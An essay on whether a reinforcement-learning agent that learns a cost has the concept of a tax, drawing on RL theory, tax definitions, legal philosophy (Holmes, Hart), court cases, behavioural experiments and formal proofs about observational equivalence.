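# Learning what an action costs and having the concept of a tax: what can be claimed about an agent

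## The question, the example agent and the basic terms

In reinforcement learning, a computer program, called an agent, learns from the results of its own actions. Researchers use such agents to simulate economies, some of which have taxes. When a tax changes, the agents often change their behaviour. Whether they have then learned about the tax depends on what it takes to have a concept, to know what something is and to report it.

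### The trading agent

The question arises even for a very small agent that chooses between trading and resting each round. If it trades, it earns 10 coins, the simulation removes 3, and it keeps 7. If it rests, it earns 4 coins and keeps them all. It starts with no information about either action, tries both, and settles on trading. Then the programmer raises the deduction from 3 coins to 7. Trading now leaves the agent 3 coins, one fewer than resting, and after some poor rounds it settles on resting.

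The agent receives only the number of coins it kept. It gets no notice of the deduction, no figure for its gross earnings and no name for whoever takes the coins. An observer, however, is reading the program's source code, where the deduction is called "tax". The observer sees the agent switch from trading to resting and says that it has "learned about taxes".

Published research contains remarks of this kind. *The AI Economist* (2020) describes a simulation in which economic agents and a planner that sets their taxes all learn by reinforcement. The planner's tax schedule has rates and brackets, much like the US federal income tax, and is the same for every agent. Neither the agents nor the planner start with any knowledge of the simulated world or of economic theory. The agents nonetheless "learn tax-avoidance behaviors", varying their incomes from one tax period to another. A later paper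 on the system, *The AI Economist* (2021), mentions "emergent tax-gaming strategies". Both phrases are apt for a reader who can compare the behaviour with the tax schedule. They leave open whether anything inside the agents represents a tax, or whether the agents have learned only that the same income pays better at some times than at others.

The observer's remark could mean at least three things. It could mean that the agent represents taxation as a concept, so that some component inside it picks out taxes as a kind of thing and the agent could reuse that component when it meets a different tax. It could mean that the agent knows what a tax is, so that it grasps some truths about taxes, such as that the payer owes the money to a public authority, and did not arrive at them just by luck. Or it could mean that the agent can report a tax. A report is a statement about one's own state that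 the state produces and that would change if the state changed. An agent that printed "I am paying a tax" every tenth round, regardless of the deduction, would not be reporting a tax.

One of these claims can be true of an agent when another is false. A tourist who pays a shelf price that includes sales tax may know what a tax is and still be unable to report that she has just paid one. A language model, which is a program trained to continue text, can give an adequate definition of a tax without ever having paid one.

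A much weaker claim is that the agent acts on a learned cost. A learned cost is the reduction in expected payoff that an agent has learned from experience to associate with an action. After the deduction rises, the trading agent expects less from trading, so it stops. One can accept this claim without any view about minds or governments.

### Reward, value function and policy

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto define reinforcement learning as learning "how to map situations to actions" so as to maximise a numerical reward. Nobody tells the learner which action is right, so it has to find out by trying. They contrast this with supervised learning, in which a program studies examples that a supervisor has labelled with the correct answer. A program could be trained that way on payments labelled "tax" and "not a tax", but the trading agent never sees such labels.

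The reward is a single number that the agent receives after each action. For the trading agent, it is the number of coins kept: 7, 4 or 3. Sutton and Barto liken rewards to pleasure and pain, and recall that their work began with the idea of "a learning system that wants something". The comparison helps newcomers, but the mathematics requires only a number and a procedure that changes the agent so that it collects more. Whether a given agent also wants or feels anything is a separate question.

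A value function is the agent's learned estimate of the total future reward from a situation or an action. Reward is what arrives now, whereas value is a prediction about the long run, and the two can diverge: a chess move that gives up a piece may lead to a won game. In the trading example no round affects the next, so the comparison between actions comes down to what each brings in a single round. Write *c* for the deduction. The true values of the two actions are then

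q(trade) = 10 − *c*  and  q(rest) = 4,

and trading pays better as long as *c* is below 6. The agent does not have this formula. It has two running estimates, Q(trade) and Q(rest), each of which moves towards the rewards that follow the action. Under the first deduction they settle near 7 and 4, and under the second, near 3 and 4. "Value function" is a grand name for something that can be very plain. Sutton and Barto introduce the idea with a tic-tac-toe player whose value function is a table holding one number for each position of the board. The trading agent's table has two entries.

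The policy is the learned mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. Sutton and Barto call it the core of the agent because the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour. Under its policy, the trading agent usually takes whichever action has the higher estimate, but now and then it makes an exploratory trade. It does this because an agent that only repeats its best action so far learns nothing new about the others. Without exploratory trades, if the agent stopped trading and the programmer then cut the deduction back to 3 coins, the agent would go on resting for ever.

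Agents differ in how much they store. Some learning methods adjust the policy directly and never estimate values. An agent that learns this way could also switch from trading to resting, so the switch alone doesn't prove that an agent has an estimate of what trading brings. The trading agent has one because the example stipulates it, but someone would have to check whether an unfamiliar agent does. Other agents have a value function and also learn a model of their environment, which predicts what will follow from an action, and they use it to plan. Sutton and Barto call methods of this kind model-based and the simpler trial-and-error methods model-free. The trading agent is model-free and stores only two numbers, with no information about where the missing coins go.

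### Representation, content and concept

A representation is an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses because it carries that information, and that can be wrong about it. The trading agent's estimate of what trading yields plausibly meets this definition. The estimate changes with the yield, and the policy uses it for that reason. It is also wrong for a few rounds after the deduction rises, when it is still near 7 but trading yields 3. A log file in which the programmer records every deduction carries more information about the deductions than the agent's two numbers do, but it isn't one of the agent's representations because the agent never reads it.

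The content of a representation is what it is about, together with what would have to be true of that thing for the representation to be correct. Suppose the estimate near 7 is a representation. Its content could be stated as "trading yields about 7 coins", "trading loses 3 coins to a deduction", or "the state taxes trade at 30 per cent". The observer may think all three are true, but different conditions would make each false. If the coins went to a thief, the statement about the state would be false, but the one about the yield would still be correct. A cause of a reading also need not be part of its content. For example, a coat can add two kilos to the reading on a bathroom scale without the reading being about coats.

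A concept is a reusable component of thought that picks out a kind of thing. Someone who thinks that income tax went up in April, that a parking fine is not a tax and that her grandfather hated taxes uses the concept of a tax in all three thoughts. Having a concept is different from having the word for it, since people can recognise a kind of thing without knowing its name, and can repeat a name without grasping what it applies to. Having a concept also seems to require more than having a representation. Q(trade) may represent the yield of trading, but the agent cannot apply that number to anything else. Accounts of concepts differ on whether the further requirement is a definition, a stock of typical examples, or a place for the concept in a wider body of beliefs.

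### What a tax is

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, needs a definition of tax that works across legal systems because it compares its members' tax revenues. The 2022 edition of its guide to classifying taxes limits the word "tax" to "compulsory unrequited payments to the general government or to a supranational authority", and the 2025 edition of its *Revenue Statistics* keeps that definition. General government includes central, state and local administrations and certain social security funds, but not public enterprises. The definition includes supranational authorities mainly because of the European Union, for which member states collect customs duties.

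Whether a payment is compulsory depends on where the obligation comes from. The UN Statistics Division's *Macroeconomic Terms Definitions*, a glossary for national accounts, distinguishes dealings between economic units that happen by mutual agreement from those that happen through the operation of the law. Unlike a purchase, a tax doesn't need the payer's agreement, because the law creates the debt. There can still be ways to avoid owing a tax. The 2018 edition of the OECD's guide lists charges for permission to hunt or to own a dog among taxes, though nobody without a dog has to pay for one, and anyone can avoid income tax by having no income. So the trading agent's ability to avoid the deduction by resting doesn't show that the deduction was voluntary.

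Taxpayers do get benefits from the government, but the OECD calls taxes "unrequited" because those benefits are not normally in proportion to what each person paid. Someone who pays twice as much income tax as her neighbour does not get twice as much street lighting. The UN glossary similarly describes transfers, the wider class, as cases where one party provides something and gets nothing in return "as a direct counterpart". The OECD applies the term broadly enough to count compulsory social security contributions as taxes, although in most countries people must have contributed in order to draw benefits. It does so partly because the size of the benefit does not necessarily depend on the size of the contribution.

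The definition is still too broad. A fine is compulsory, goes to the government and buys nothing, so the OECD has to exclude fines by name, along with other penalties and compulsory loans. According to Pitzer, in a paper on the International Monetary Fund's website, no further feature that separates taxes from other compulsory, unrequited payments to government emerged from the discussions behind the Fund's 2001 manual on government finance statistics. To judge what an agent has learned, it is enough to define a tax slightly more fully, as a compulsory payment to a public authority, set by rule, for which the payer gets nothing specific in return. "Set by rule" means that the law fixes in advance who owes and how much. This excludes money that an official simply takes for himself, but it does not exclude fines.

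Every part of this definition concerns a relation between a payer, an authority and a rule. The observer supplies all three in the trading example. The simulation contains a line of code that subtracts coins, and the agent receives what remains.

### Why the difference matters

An observer who credits the agent with more than a learned cost will mispredict its behaviour when circumstances change. Suppose that, while the agent is resting, the authorities of its simulated world abolish the tax and announce the change. A person who knew what a tax was and trusted the announcement would trade in the next round. The agent keeps resting until one of its exploratory trades brings in the full 10 coins, and perhaps for some rounds after that, if a single good result moves its estimate only part of the way.

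Or suppose the programmer adds a new action, fishing, which earns 12 coins and falls under the same deduction of 7. Someone who understood the deduction as a tax on all earnings could work out before ever fishing that it would leave 5 coins, one more than resting. The trading agent's experience of trading gave it an estimate only for trading, so it has no estimate for fishing until it has fished.

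Success in such cases does not prove that an agent has the concept of a tax, however. If the agent had one more input, a signpost showing the current deduction, it could learn that high figures on the post go with poor rounds of trading. An agent with a model of its environment could also subtract the posted figure from the gross earnings of any action, including fishing. Both agents could respond to a newly posted figure at once, without any information about authorities or obligations. We could say that they had learned something about how the loss depends on circumstances, which is more than the trading agent has learned.

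The choice of words also affects what people infer about the system's mind. A person who avoids a tax usually knows that the tax exists, believes she would otherwise owe it, and intends to keep the money. *The AI Economist* uses the term "tax-avoidance behaviors" for agents varying their income between periods. An agent could learn to do this from the difference in payoff alone, so the behavior is not evidence that it has beliefs about a tax collector or wants to outwit one. A reader who takes the term in its everyday sense will infer both.

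The opposite mistake is to conclude from the weaker claim that the stronger ones are false. An accountant playing the same game for the same coins would also trade while the deduction was 3 and rest once it had risen to 7. She has the concept of a tax and could say that she was paying one, and her record of trades and rests could match the agent's round for round.

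## Taxes, fines, fees and thefts that cost the same

The trading agent receives only the coins it keeps, so its reward doesn't depend on where the others went. Suppose the deduction stays at 3 coins per trade and only the reason for it changes. In one version of the simulated world, a tax office takes the coins. In another, a court takes them as a fine for trading in the market square. In a third, a licensing body charges them as a fee for checking the trader's scales before each sale. In a fourth, a thief takes them. In a fifth, they fall through a hole in the trader's purse on the way home.

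A human trader who knew what had happened would see five quite different situations.

| Where the coins go | By what right | Was the trade wrong? | What the trader gets in return | What she may demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a tax office | A law that taxes every trade | No | Nothing specific | A correct bill, and a refund if she overpaid |
| To a court, as a fine | A law that forbids the trade, and a ruling that she broke it | Yes | Nothing | A hearing, and her money back if she wins an appeal |
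| To a licensing body, as a fee | A rule that sets the price of an inspection | No | The inspection | The inspection, or her money back |
| To a thief | None | No | Nothing | Her coins back from the thief |
| Through a hole in the purse | Nobody claims one | No | Nothing | Nothing from anybody |

The example fee in this table is for an inspection because a fee for a permit alone, such as a hunting licence, may count as a tax under the OECD's classification.

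In all five worlds, the agent's two estimates settle near 7 and 4, and it trades. If the programmer replaced the tax office with the thief, neither estimate would change.

### The argument from equal loss

The example supports a short argument:

1. A tax, a fine, a fee, a theft and a hole in a purse can all impose the same loss.
2. The concept of a tax separates the first of these from the other four.
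3. So sensitivity to the loss is not sufficient for having the concept of a tax.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that someone who has a concept separating two cases can treat them differently in thought, at least when she has the information that tells them apart. That condition is needed because people who have the concept of a tax can still fail to spot one, like a tourist who pays sales tax without realising it. The tourist can correct herself if a shop assistant explains the receipt, but an agent sensitive only to the size of the loss cannot use the explanation.

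The first premise is only that the losses *can* be the same. In real life they tend to follow different patterns. Thieves strike irregularly, holes get bigger, and courts may fine repeat offenders more heavily. An agent could learn such patterns and behave differently in the world with the thief than in the world with the tax office. It would then have learned something about the cost structure, which is how the loss depends on circumstances. But a gang that collects 3 coins on every sale would produce the same pattern as the tax, so the agent would respond to both in the same way.

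The conclusion is consistent with an agent both responding to the loss and having the concept of a tax, as the accountant does.

### Holmes's bad man

The second premise is easy to accept for the thief and the hole, but harder to defend for the fine. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wants to know only the law to look at it as a bad man does. The bad man has no scruples, but he wants to avoid losing money or going to jail, so he wants to know what the courts are likely to do. For Holmes, a legal duty is only a prediction that a person who does or omits certain things will suffer for it by the judgment of a court. He then asks what the bad man would see as "the difference between being fined and taxed a certain sum".

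Holmes supports this by comparing two ways of taking property. Some statutes authorise one party to take another's property if it pays compensation. Someone who takes property wrongfully and cannot give it back also has to pay. In both cases a jury assesses the fair value, and the taker pays that much and no more. Lawyers call one taking right and the other wrong, but the distinction doesn't matter to the bad man if the payments are equal. Holmes could think of only two other legal disadvantages of the wrongful act. A contract to do something prohibited is unlawful, and a wrongdoer who has to pay all the damages cannot recover a share from his accomplices. He thought the law could drop both rules without much disturbance.

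If Holmes is right, the first two rows of the table differ mainly in moral terms, and an agent that treats a fine and a tax alike has missed almost nothing that matters legally. The working definition of a tax gives his view some support because it also fits fines. The two differ in whether the act was wrong, which is a fact about the trade rather than the payment.

The objection does not apply to the other three rows, however. The bad man cares about what courts will do, and courts treat these cases differently. A court may order a thief to return the coins, or a licensing body to carry out an inspection that the trader has paid for, but it will do nothing about a hole in a purse. So one could concede to Holmes that taxes and fines belong together, and weaken the second premise to the claim that the concept of a tax separates taxes from thefts, fees and accidents. The conclusion would still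 follow, since the trading agent makes no predictions about courts and responds to all of these in the same way.

Someone can be indifferent to a distinction and still be able to draw it. The bad man doesn't care whether he pays a tax or a fine of the same size, but he could still say which one the court had imposed. He would have to know which it was to work out whether a contract to split the profits of his trading was enforceable. The trading agent isn't indifferent between taxes and fines in this sense, because it has no information that would let it tell them apart.

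### Hart's reply

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that looking at law only through the unpleasant consequences of breaking it leaves out obligation. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discusses a gunman who orders someone to hand over his money and threatens to shoot him if he refuses. The victim is obliged to pay, in the sense that he has little choice. But he has no obligation to pay, and he does nothing wrong if he runs away. A theory that explains obligation as the likelihood of suffering for disobedience cannot easily account for this, because the victim is very likely to suffer if he disobeys.

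Hart's alternative starts from what he called the internal point of view, the standpoint of people who accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct and that of others. They use the rule to make demands, criticise those who break it and admit their own lapses. An outsider could record that traders regularly lose 3 coins and that those who refuse to pay lose more. That record might be completely accurate and still omit that traders *owe* the coins, or that some of them think others should pay too.

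Hart was interested in a different character from the bad man, the "puzzled man", who wants to know what the law really is, in the paraphrase given by *Hart and the Concepts of Law*. Suppose this man plays the trading game and wants to comply with the law. If the 3 coins are a tax, the trade is legal, so he can trade and keep 7. If they are a fine, the law forbids the trade, so he rests and gets 4. The bad man trades in both cases. The loss is 3 coins either way, so only someone who distinguishes a tax from a fine and cares about the difference would change his behaviour.

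Holmes could accept much of this. He granted that there is a wider point of view than the bad man's, and said he was setting morality aside only to learn and understand the law. His lecture gives a good reason to keep moral connotations out of a lawyer's predictions, but a much weaker reason to say that people have no concept that separates a tax from a fine, since anyone who wants to stay within the law needs that concept.

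### One payment and two legal answers

Holmes noted that courts often had to decide whether a payment was a penalty or a tax. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the US Supreme Court had to decide this for the same payment under two different laws. The Affordable Care Act required nearly all Americans to get health insurance or make a payment, and opponents challenged this requirement before it took effect.

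An older statute, the Anti-Injunction Act, bars lawsuits to stop the assessment or collection of a tax, so people have to pay first and then sue for a refund. It would have blocked the challenge if the payment had been a tax under the Act. The Supreme Court (2012) ruled that the Act didn't apply. Congress had called the payment a "penalty", not a "tax", and the Court took this as a sign that Congress did not intend the Act to cover it.

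The label did not settle the constitutional question. The federal government needed a constitutional power to impose the requirement, and Chief Justice Roberts and the four dissenting justices concluded that its power to regulate commerce was not enough. That left its power to tax. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NFIB v. Sebelius*, the Court took a "functional approach", which considers how a payment works as well as its name, and found that this payment was a tax. Four justices joined Roberts in this part of his opinion. SCOTUSblog's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* gives the overall vote as 5–4.

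The two rulings are less contradictory than they look, because they answer different questions. The first is about what Congress meant by a word it had used in one statute and avoided in another. The second is about whether Congress had the power to do what it did, which its choice of words could hardly settle. Still, the rulings show that no single legal test determines what counts as a "tax" for every purpose. Holmes had found two minor consequences of the classification, but here it determined whether people could sue before they paid and whether the requirement was valid at all.

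The concept of a tax is therefore unclear at its boundary, at least where taxes meet penalties. Judges with full information could not agree about this payment, so nobody should require an agent to sort every payment into "tax" and "not a tax" as though each had one right answer. The second premise requires only some clear cases on each side, and money lost through a hole in a purse is clearly not a tax for the purposes of either law.

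### Disliking a tax more than its cost

If people draw these distinctions, their behaviour may depend on the kind of payment as well as the amount. Sussman and Olivola (*Axe the Tax*, 2011) tested this in experiments on what they call tax aversion, a dislike of taxes that goes beyond the money they cost.

In the first experiment, 191 Americans imagined buying a television. One shop was a 5-minute drive away and offered no discount. The other was 30 minutes away. Some participants read that the distant shop sold the television tax-free, equivalent to an 8% discount, and others read that it gave a 9% discount, with no mention of tax. The tax-free offer saved less money, but 76% of those who saw it chose the longer drive, against 59% of those who saw the ordinary discount. The researchers acknowledged that some people might have suspected that a television discounted by the shop was faulty.

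Their second experiment therefore compared two sales. The 351 participants imagined queuing for a jacket at 9% off, in either an "axe-the-tax" sale or a "customer rewards" sale. On average, they were willing to wait about 32 minutes for the tax sale and 26 for the rewards sale.

In a third study, on investment rather than shopping, 47 participants chose between two equally risky bonds. One paid $400 a year with $100 of tax, and the other paid $300 tax-free. Both left the investor with $300, so a learner that attended only to what it kept would have no reason to prefer either. The untaxed bond was chosen by 77% of participants.

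Politics seemed to matter too. In the fourth experiment, participants imagined a job in one of two countries and could avoid a yearly cost by accepting a longer commute. Among supporters of parties the researchers classed as anti-tax, 64% accepted the longer commute to avoid $4,000 in tax, but only 28% to avoid $5,000 in food costs. Supporters of pro-tax parties showed no significant difference. These groups were small, with only 57 people on the anti-tax side.

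In *Are consumption taxes really disliked more than equivalent costs?*, Olsen, Kogler and colleagues (2019) repeated the two shopping experiments with much larger samples. Reviewers approved their design before they collected any data. They also ran both experiments in the UK, where the displayed price already includes value added tax, and adjusted the discounts to match the British rate of 20%. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is for the tax-related discount and the second is for the ordinary one.

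| Measure | Original (US) | Repeat (US) | Repeat (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who chose the longer drive | 76% v 59% | 66% v 64% | 80% v 79% |
| "Yes" answers when asked about waiting times | 53% v 43% | 46% v 41% | 56% v 53% |

Only the American queuing experiment produced a significant difference in the new data, and the effect was small. Olsen and colleagues also found no sign that political views changed the result. They did not repeat the bond or commuting experiments, so those findings rest on the original data. The shopping results no longer support a claim that people in general strongly prefer avoiding a tax to avoiding an equal cost.

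In the repeated television experiment, 92% of those who saw the tax-related offer later remembered what type of discount it was, so the weak result doesn't suggest that participants failed to notice the tax. Someone who understands taxes also has a good reason to ignore the label. The researchers point out that a shop advertising a tax-free sale still has to pay the tax to the authorities, so the customer is just getting a discount. A shopper who knew this would treat the two offers alike, and so would an agent that only compared prices.

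A strong response to the label would not show a grasp of taxation either. An agent could learn to avoid options marked "tax" because they had usually brought lower rewards, and keep avoiding them when the rewards were equal. A further experiment by Sussman and Olivola is more informative because it changed what participants were thinking about while keeping the label the same. Before considering the longer commute, participants listed three uses of their taxes that they approved of, three that they disapproved of, or nothing. Among anti-tax participants, 68% preferred the longer commute to a $5,000 tax after listing bad uses, compared with 51% after listing good ones. Among pro-tax participants, the share stayed close to 48% whatever they had listed.

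This is what we would expect if people connect a tax with how the government spends the money. The evidence is fairly weak, because the difference in how the two political groups responded to the lists was not statistically significant. But dislike of the word "tax" alone would not explain why thinking about roads or bank bailouts changed how anti-tax participants felt about the same $5,000.

### The day-care fine

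A cost learner should do less of something when it becomes more expensive. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, reported a case where people did more of it. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with the children if parents were late. After four weeks of observation, six centres chosen at random posted a notice that parents more than 10 minutes late would be fined 10 shekels per child. For comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The other four centres charged nothing. The six centres cancelled the fine at the start of week 17.

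In the centres with the fine, the average number of late arrivals per week rose from 8 before the fine to about 16 while it was in force, and was almost 19 in the four weeks after it ended. In the other centres it drifted down from 10 to about 8. If the trading agent had been choosing whether to be late in the parents' position, its estimate of the value of being late would have fallen by 10 shekels when the fine began and recovered after it ended. It would probably have been late less often during the fine and then returned to its old level.

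The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. In *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'* (2005), as quoted by Econlib, he complained that nobody checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini responded in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) with new data from ten centres over 18 weeks. This time they recorded each family's lateness, and the managers agreed to take calls from Rubinstein. Lateness rose again in the six centres with a fine, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who were already often late. The second study makes the finding more credible, although the same two researchers ran both.

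The first of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations is that the fine gives parents information. Their contract did not specify what would happen if they were late, and they may have worried that a manager would eventually expel a child. A fine of 10 shekels suggests that the manager will do nothing worse. A parent for whom being late is worth more than 10 shekels now has good reason to be late more often, and cancelling the fine does not restore the old fear. The bad man would reason the same way, without caring whether lateness was wrong.

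In the second explanation, parents first saw the teacher's extra time as a kindness that they should not exploit, but the fine led them to see it as a service they could buy as much of as they wanted. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, the researchers have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They find some support for the general idea in another experiment, in which they paid people a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Participants who were also promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra.

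The researchers say they cannot rule out either explanation. Only the second requires parents to classify the payment, and they would have classified it as a price even though the notice called it a fine. All six centres used the same word for the same sum, so the study cannot separate the effect of the word from the effect of learning that lateness cost 10 shekels and no more. Separating them would require another group of centres that charged the same 10 shekels as a "late collection fee".

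## What an agent stores when it learns a cost

When the fine was introduced, the parents in Haifa already had a contract, an opinion of the manager and ideas about what counts as a favour. The trading agent has only two numbers and a rule for changing them, so we can list everything it stores.

### The estimates, trade by trade

After each trade, the agent adjusts its estimate of what trading yields:

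new estimate = old estimate + 0.5 × (payoff − old estimate).

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the amount by which the payoff was above or below the estimate. The factor 0.5 is the learning rate, which sets how much of the error goes into the new estimate. Resting has its own estimate, which has settled at 4.

| Trade | Deduction | Payoff | Old estimate | Prediction error | New estimate |
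|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 7 | 0 | +7 | 3.5 |
| Second | 3 | 7 | 3.5 | +3.5 | 5.25 |
| Third | 3 | 7 | 5.25 | +1.75 | 6.125 |
| After many more | 3 | 7 | about 7 | about 0 | about 7 |
| First after the rise | 7 | 3 | 7 | −4 | 5 |
| Second after the rise | 7 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Third after the rise | 7 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 3.5 |

Each trade halves the distance between the estimate and the current payoff. After *n* trades at a steady payoff *r*, an estimate that began at Q₀ has reached

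Qₙ = r + 0.5ⁿ × (Q₀ − r).

After the second poor trade, the agent's estimate for trading equals its estimate for resting. If the agent breaks the tie by trading again, a third poor trade lowers the estimate for trading to 3.5, and the agent switches to resting.

If the government then repeals the tax, an agent that never explores keeps resting, so it never corrects its estimate, which is now 6.5 coins too low. An agent that explores needs only one trade, which raises the estimate from 3.5 to 6.75. A slower learner may need more trades. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an estimate that has fallen to 3, the first untaxed trade raises the estimate to 3.7, which is still too low to make trading look better than resting. The second raises it to 4.33, which is high enough.

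The agent never stores the deduction. Earnings of 10 with a deduction of 3 lead to an estimate of 7, and so do earnings of 7 with no deduction. Each update also overwrites the previous estimate, so after the estimate falls from 7 to 3.5, the agent has only the 3.5 to act on. That fall is the learned cost in this example, and only someone who recorded both figures can calculate it.

Before the tax increase, the agent's estimate of what trading yields only went up, even though the tax of 3 coins applied from the first trade. An agent that has always paid a tax learns what trading yields after tax and has no higher figure to compare it with. The closest it comes to registering the increase is the prediction error of −4, which lasts for one update. The error would have been the same if the tax had stayed at 3 coins and customers had started paying 6 coins instead of 10.

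### Same experience, same agent

For an agent that stores two estimates, replacing the tax office with a thief makes no difference. The same can be proved for any learner, including a very large neural network.

Let *m* be everything inside the learner at a given moment, including its estimates, its memory and the settings of any neural network. Let *h* be the history so far, meaning the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards. The proof makes three assumptions:

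- The learner chooses its next action *a* using only *m*, perhaps with some randomness.
- The world returns an observation *o* and a reward *r*, with probabilities that depend only on *h* and *a*.
- The learner then moves to a new internal state *m*′ using only *m*, *a*, *o* and *r*, again perhaps with some randomness.

Two worlds can return observations and rewards with the same probabilities after every history and action, yet differ in every other way. The claim is that if the same learner starts in both, then after any number of rounds, each combination of the learner's history and internal state has the same probability in both worlds.

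This is true at the start, when the history is empty and the learner is the same. Suppose it is true after some number of rounds. The probability that the next round adds *a*, *o* and *r* to the history and leaves the learner in state *m*′ is

P(h, a, o, r, m′) = Σₘ P(h, m) × P(a | m) × P(o, r | h, a) × P(m′ | m, a, o, r),

where the sum covers every internal state the learner could have been in. The first factor is the same in both worlds by supposition. The second and fourth are the same because they describe the learner, and the third because the two worlds return the same things. So the claim also holds one round later, and repeating the step extends it to any number of rounds.

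If learning is deterministic, or both runs use the same random draws, the learner ends in the same state in both worlds. Otherwise, its final state has the same probability distribution in both worlds, so any difference between the two runs is due to chance.

The world with the tax office and the world with the thief meet the condition, since both return 7 coins for a trade and 4 for a rest. If a coin toss decided which of the two worlds an agent trained in, someone who could read every number in the trained agent's memory would still have only a 50% chance of guessing the world correctly. More training or a bigger network would not improve the odds.

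Economists who study people's choices face a similar problem, which they call identification. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes it as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from observationally equivalent alternatives. Although Rawat says reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally been in a better position because they own the process that generates the data, the agents they train have only the data.

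Animals that work for food raise the same issue. Suppose an experimenter gives a pigeon grain for pecking a key. She could cut this wage by a quarter, or keep the wage the same and remove a quarter of the grain before the pigeon can reach it. The pigeon gets the same grain for the same pecks either way, so a drop in pecking would show how it trades effort against food, but not that it was responding to a tax rather than a lower wage. Free grain is equally ambiguous, because the experimenter could describe it as a gift or as a benefit funded by taxes.

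### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that agents from the two worlds do not differ internally. It does not show that their states have no content, and in both worlds the estimate near 7 plausibly represents the yield of trading. Some philosophers think that what a state is about depends partly on its history outside the agent. If they are right, two identical states could differ in content.

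The proof also applies to the accountant. If she sees only how many coins she has kept, she will end up in the same state of mind whether a tax office or a thief took the rest. She may wonder which it was, but the game gives her no evidence either way. Unlike the trading agent, she already had the concepts of tax and theft when she started. The proof therefore shows that this stream of experience cannot teach a learner to tell the two worlds apart, but not that the learner lacks the concepts, since she may have had them before the game began.

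Finally, the two worlds must give the agent the same observations. Suppose the agent sees a slip of paper before each round, blue if the tax office will collect that day and red if the thief will. The agent could then store the difference between the tax office and the thief, but a learner trained for reward may have no use for it.

### Merging situations that pay the same

Suppose the tax office and the thief each take 3 coins. An agent could keep separate estimates for blue and red days. After three trades on blue days, its blue estimate would be 6.125 but its red estimate would still be 0, so it would have to learn about trading again on red days. An agent that ignored the colour would apply what it had learned to both kinds of day and lose nothing by doing so.

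State abstraction means treating different states of the world as one, and bisimulation is a strict test of when this is harmless. A grouping of states passes if any two states in the same group give, for every action, the same expected reward and the same probability of moving into each group. States in the same group then have the same value under the best policy, so an agent that is told only the group can do as well as one that is told the exact state.

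The agent can group blue and red days together as long as the colour doesn't help to predict later rewards. If a court returns the stolen coins to one trader in ten, a trade on a red day yields 7.3 coins on average, and the colour does help. The agent then has a reason to keep the colours apart, but it only needs to store that a trade yields 0.3 coins more on red days.

Passing the test makes merging the colours harmless, but doesn't force an agent to merge them. A table with an entry for each colour always keeps them separate, while a neural network might or might not merge them. Training for reward gives the agent no reason to preserve a distinction that never affects reward.

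### What a model adds

Some agents also store a model of their environment, and we might look for the tax there. But economics and reinforcement learning use the word "model" differently. Rawat explains that an economist's model specifies people's preferences, beliefs and constraints, along with an equilibrium concept. In reinforcement learning, a model consists of a reward function and the probability of each next state after each action.

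Such a model helps when a cost takes more than one step to arrive. Suppose the agent starts each day at home, where it can rest for 4 coins or walk to the market and trade. Walking earns nothing itself, so its value comes entirely from the trade that follows. A model-free agent stores one estimate for walking and another for trading. Each time it reaches the market, it moves its walking estimate halfway towards its current trading estimate. A model-based agent stores the reward for trading and the fact that walking leads to the market, and calculates the value of walking from these when needed. Both agents initially value walking at 7 coins, and then the deduction rises to 7 coins.

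| Trips since the rise | Estimate for trading, both agents | Value of walking, model-free | Value of walking, model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 4.25 | stays at home |
| 5 | 3.125 | 3.75 | stays at home |

The model-based agent gives up after three trips and the model-free agent after five. Psychologists use a similar difference in outcome devaluation, which tests whether an animal stops working for a reward it no longer wants. But neither agent stores information about who takes the coins. The model-based agent has the same figure for trading as the model-free agent, plus a link between the walk and the market.

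A better model would not necessarily include the collector either. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should model only what it needs for planning. Their definition uses the Bellman update, a standard step in calculating values:

T v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)].

Here *s* is the current state, *A* is the action the policy selects, *r* is the reward and *S*′ is the next state. The function *v* assigns a number to each state, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. E is the average over chance. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions *v* if they produce the same result for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets.

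Suppose a trade pays 7 coins and the deducted coins end up in the treasury. A false model predicts the same payoff but puts the deducted coins in a thief's hideout. If γ is 0.9 and *v* gives both outcomes a value of 20, each model produces 7 + 0.9 × 20 = 25, so the false model is just as good for planning. With a second function that assigns 1 to the treasury and 0 to the hideout, the true model gives 7.9 and the false one gives 7, so they are no longer value equivalent.

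As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one. Grimm and colleagues calculate that when the rewards are known and the policies and functions are suitably independent, the set of equivalent models has at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) dimensions, for |S| states, |A| actions, *m* policies and *k* functions. In a world with 4 states and 2 actions, the set of possible transition probabilities has 24 dimensions. Two policies and two functions reduce this to at most 16, while two policies and four functions leave only the true model.

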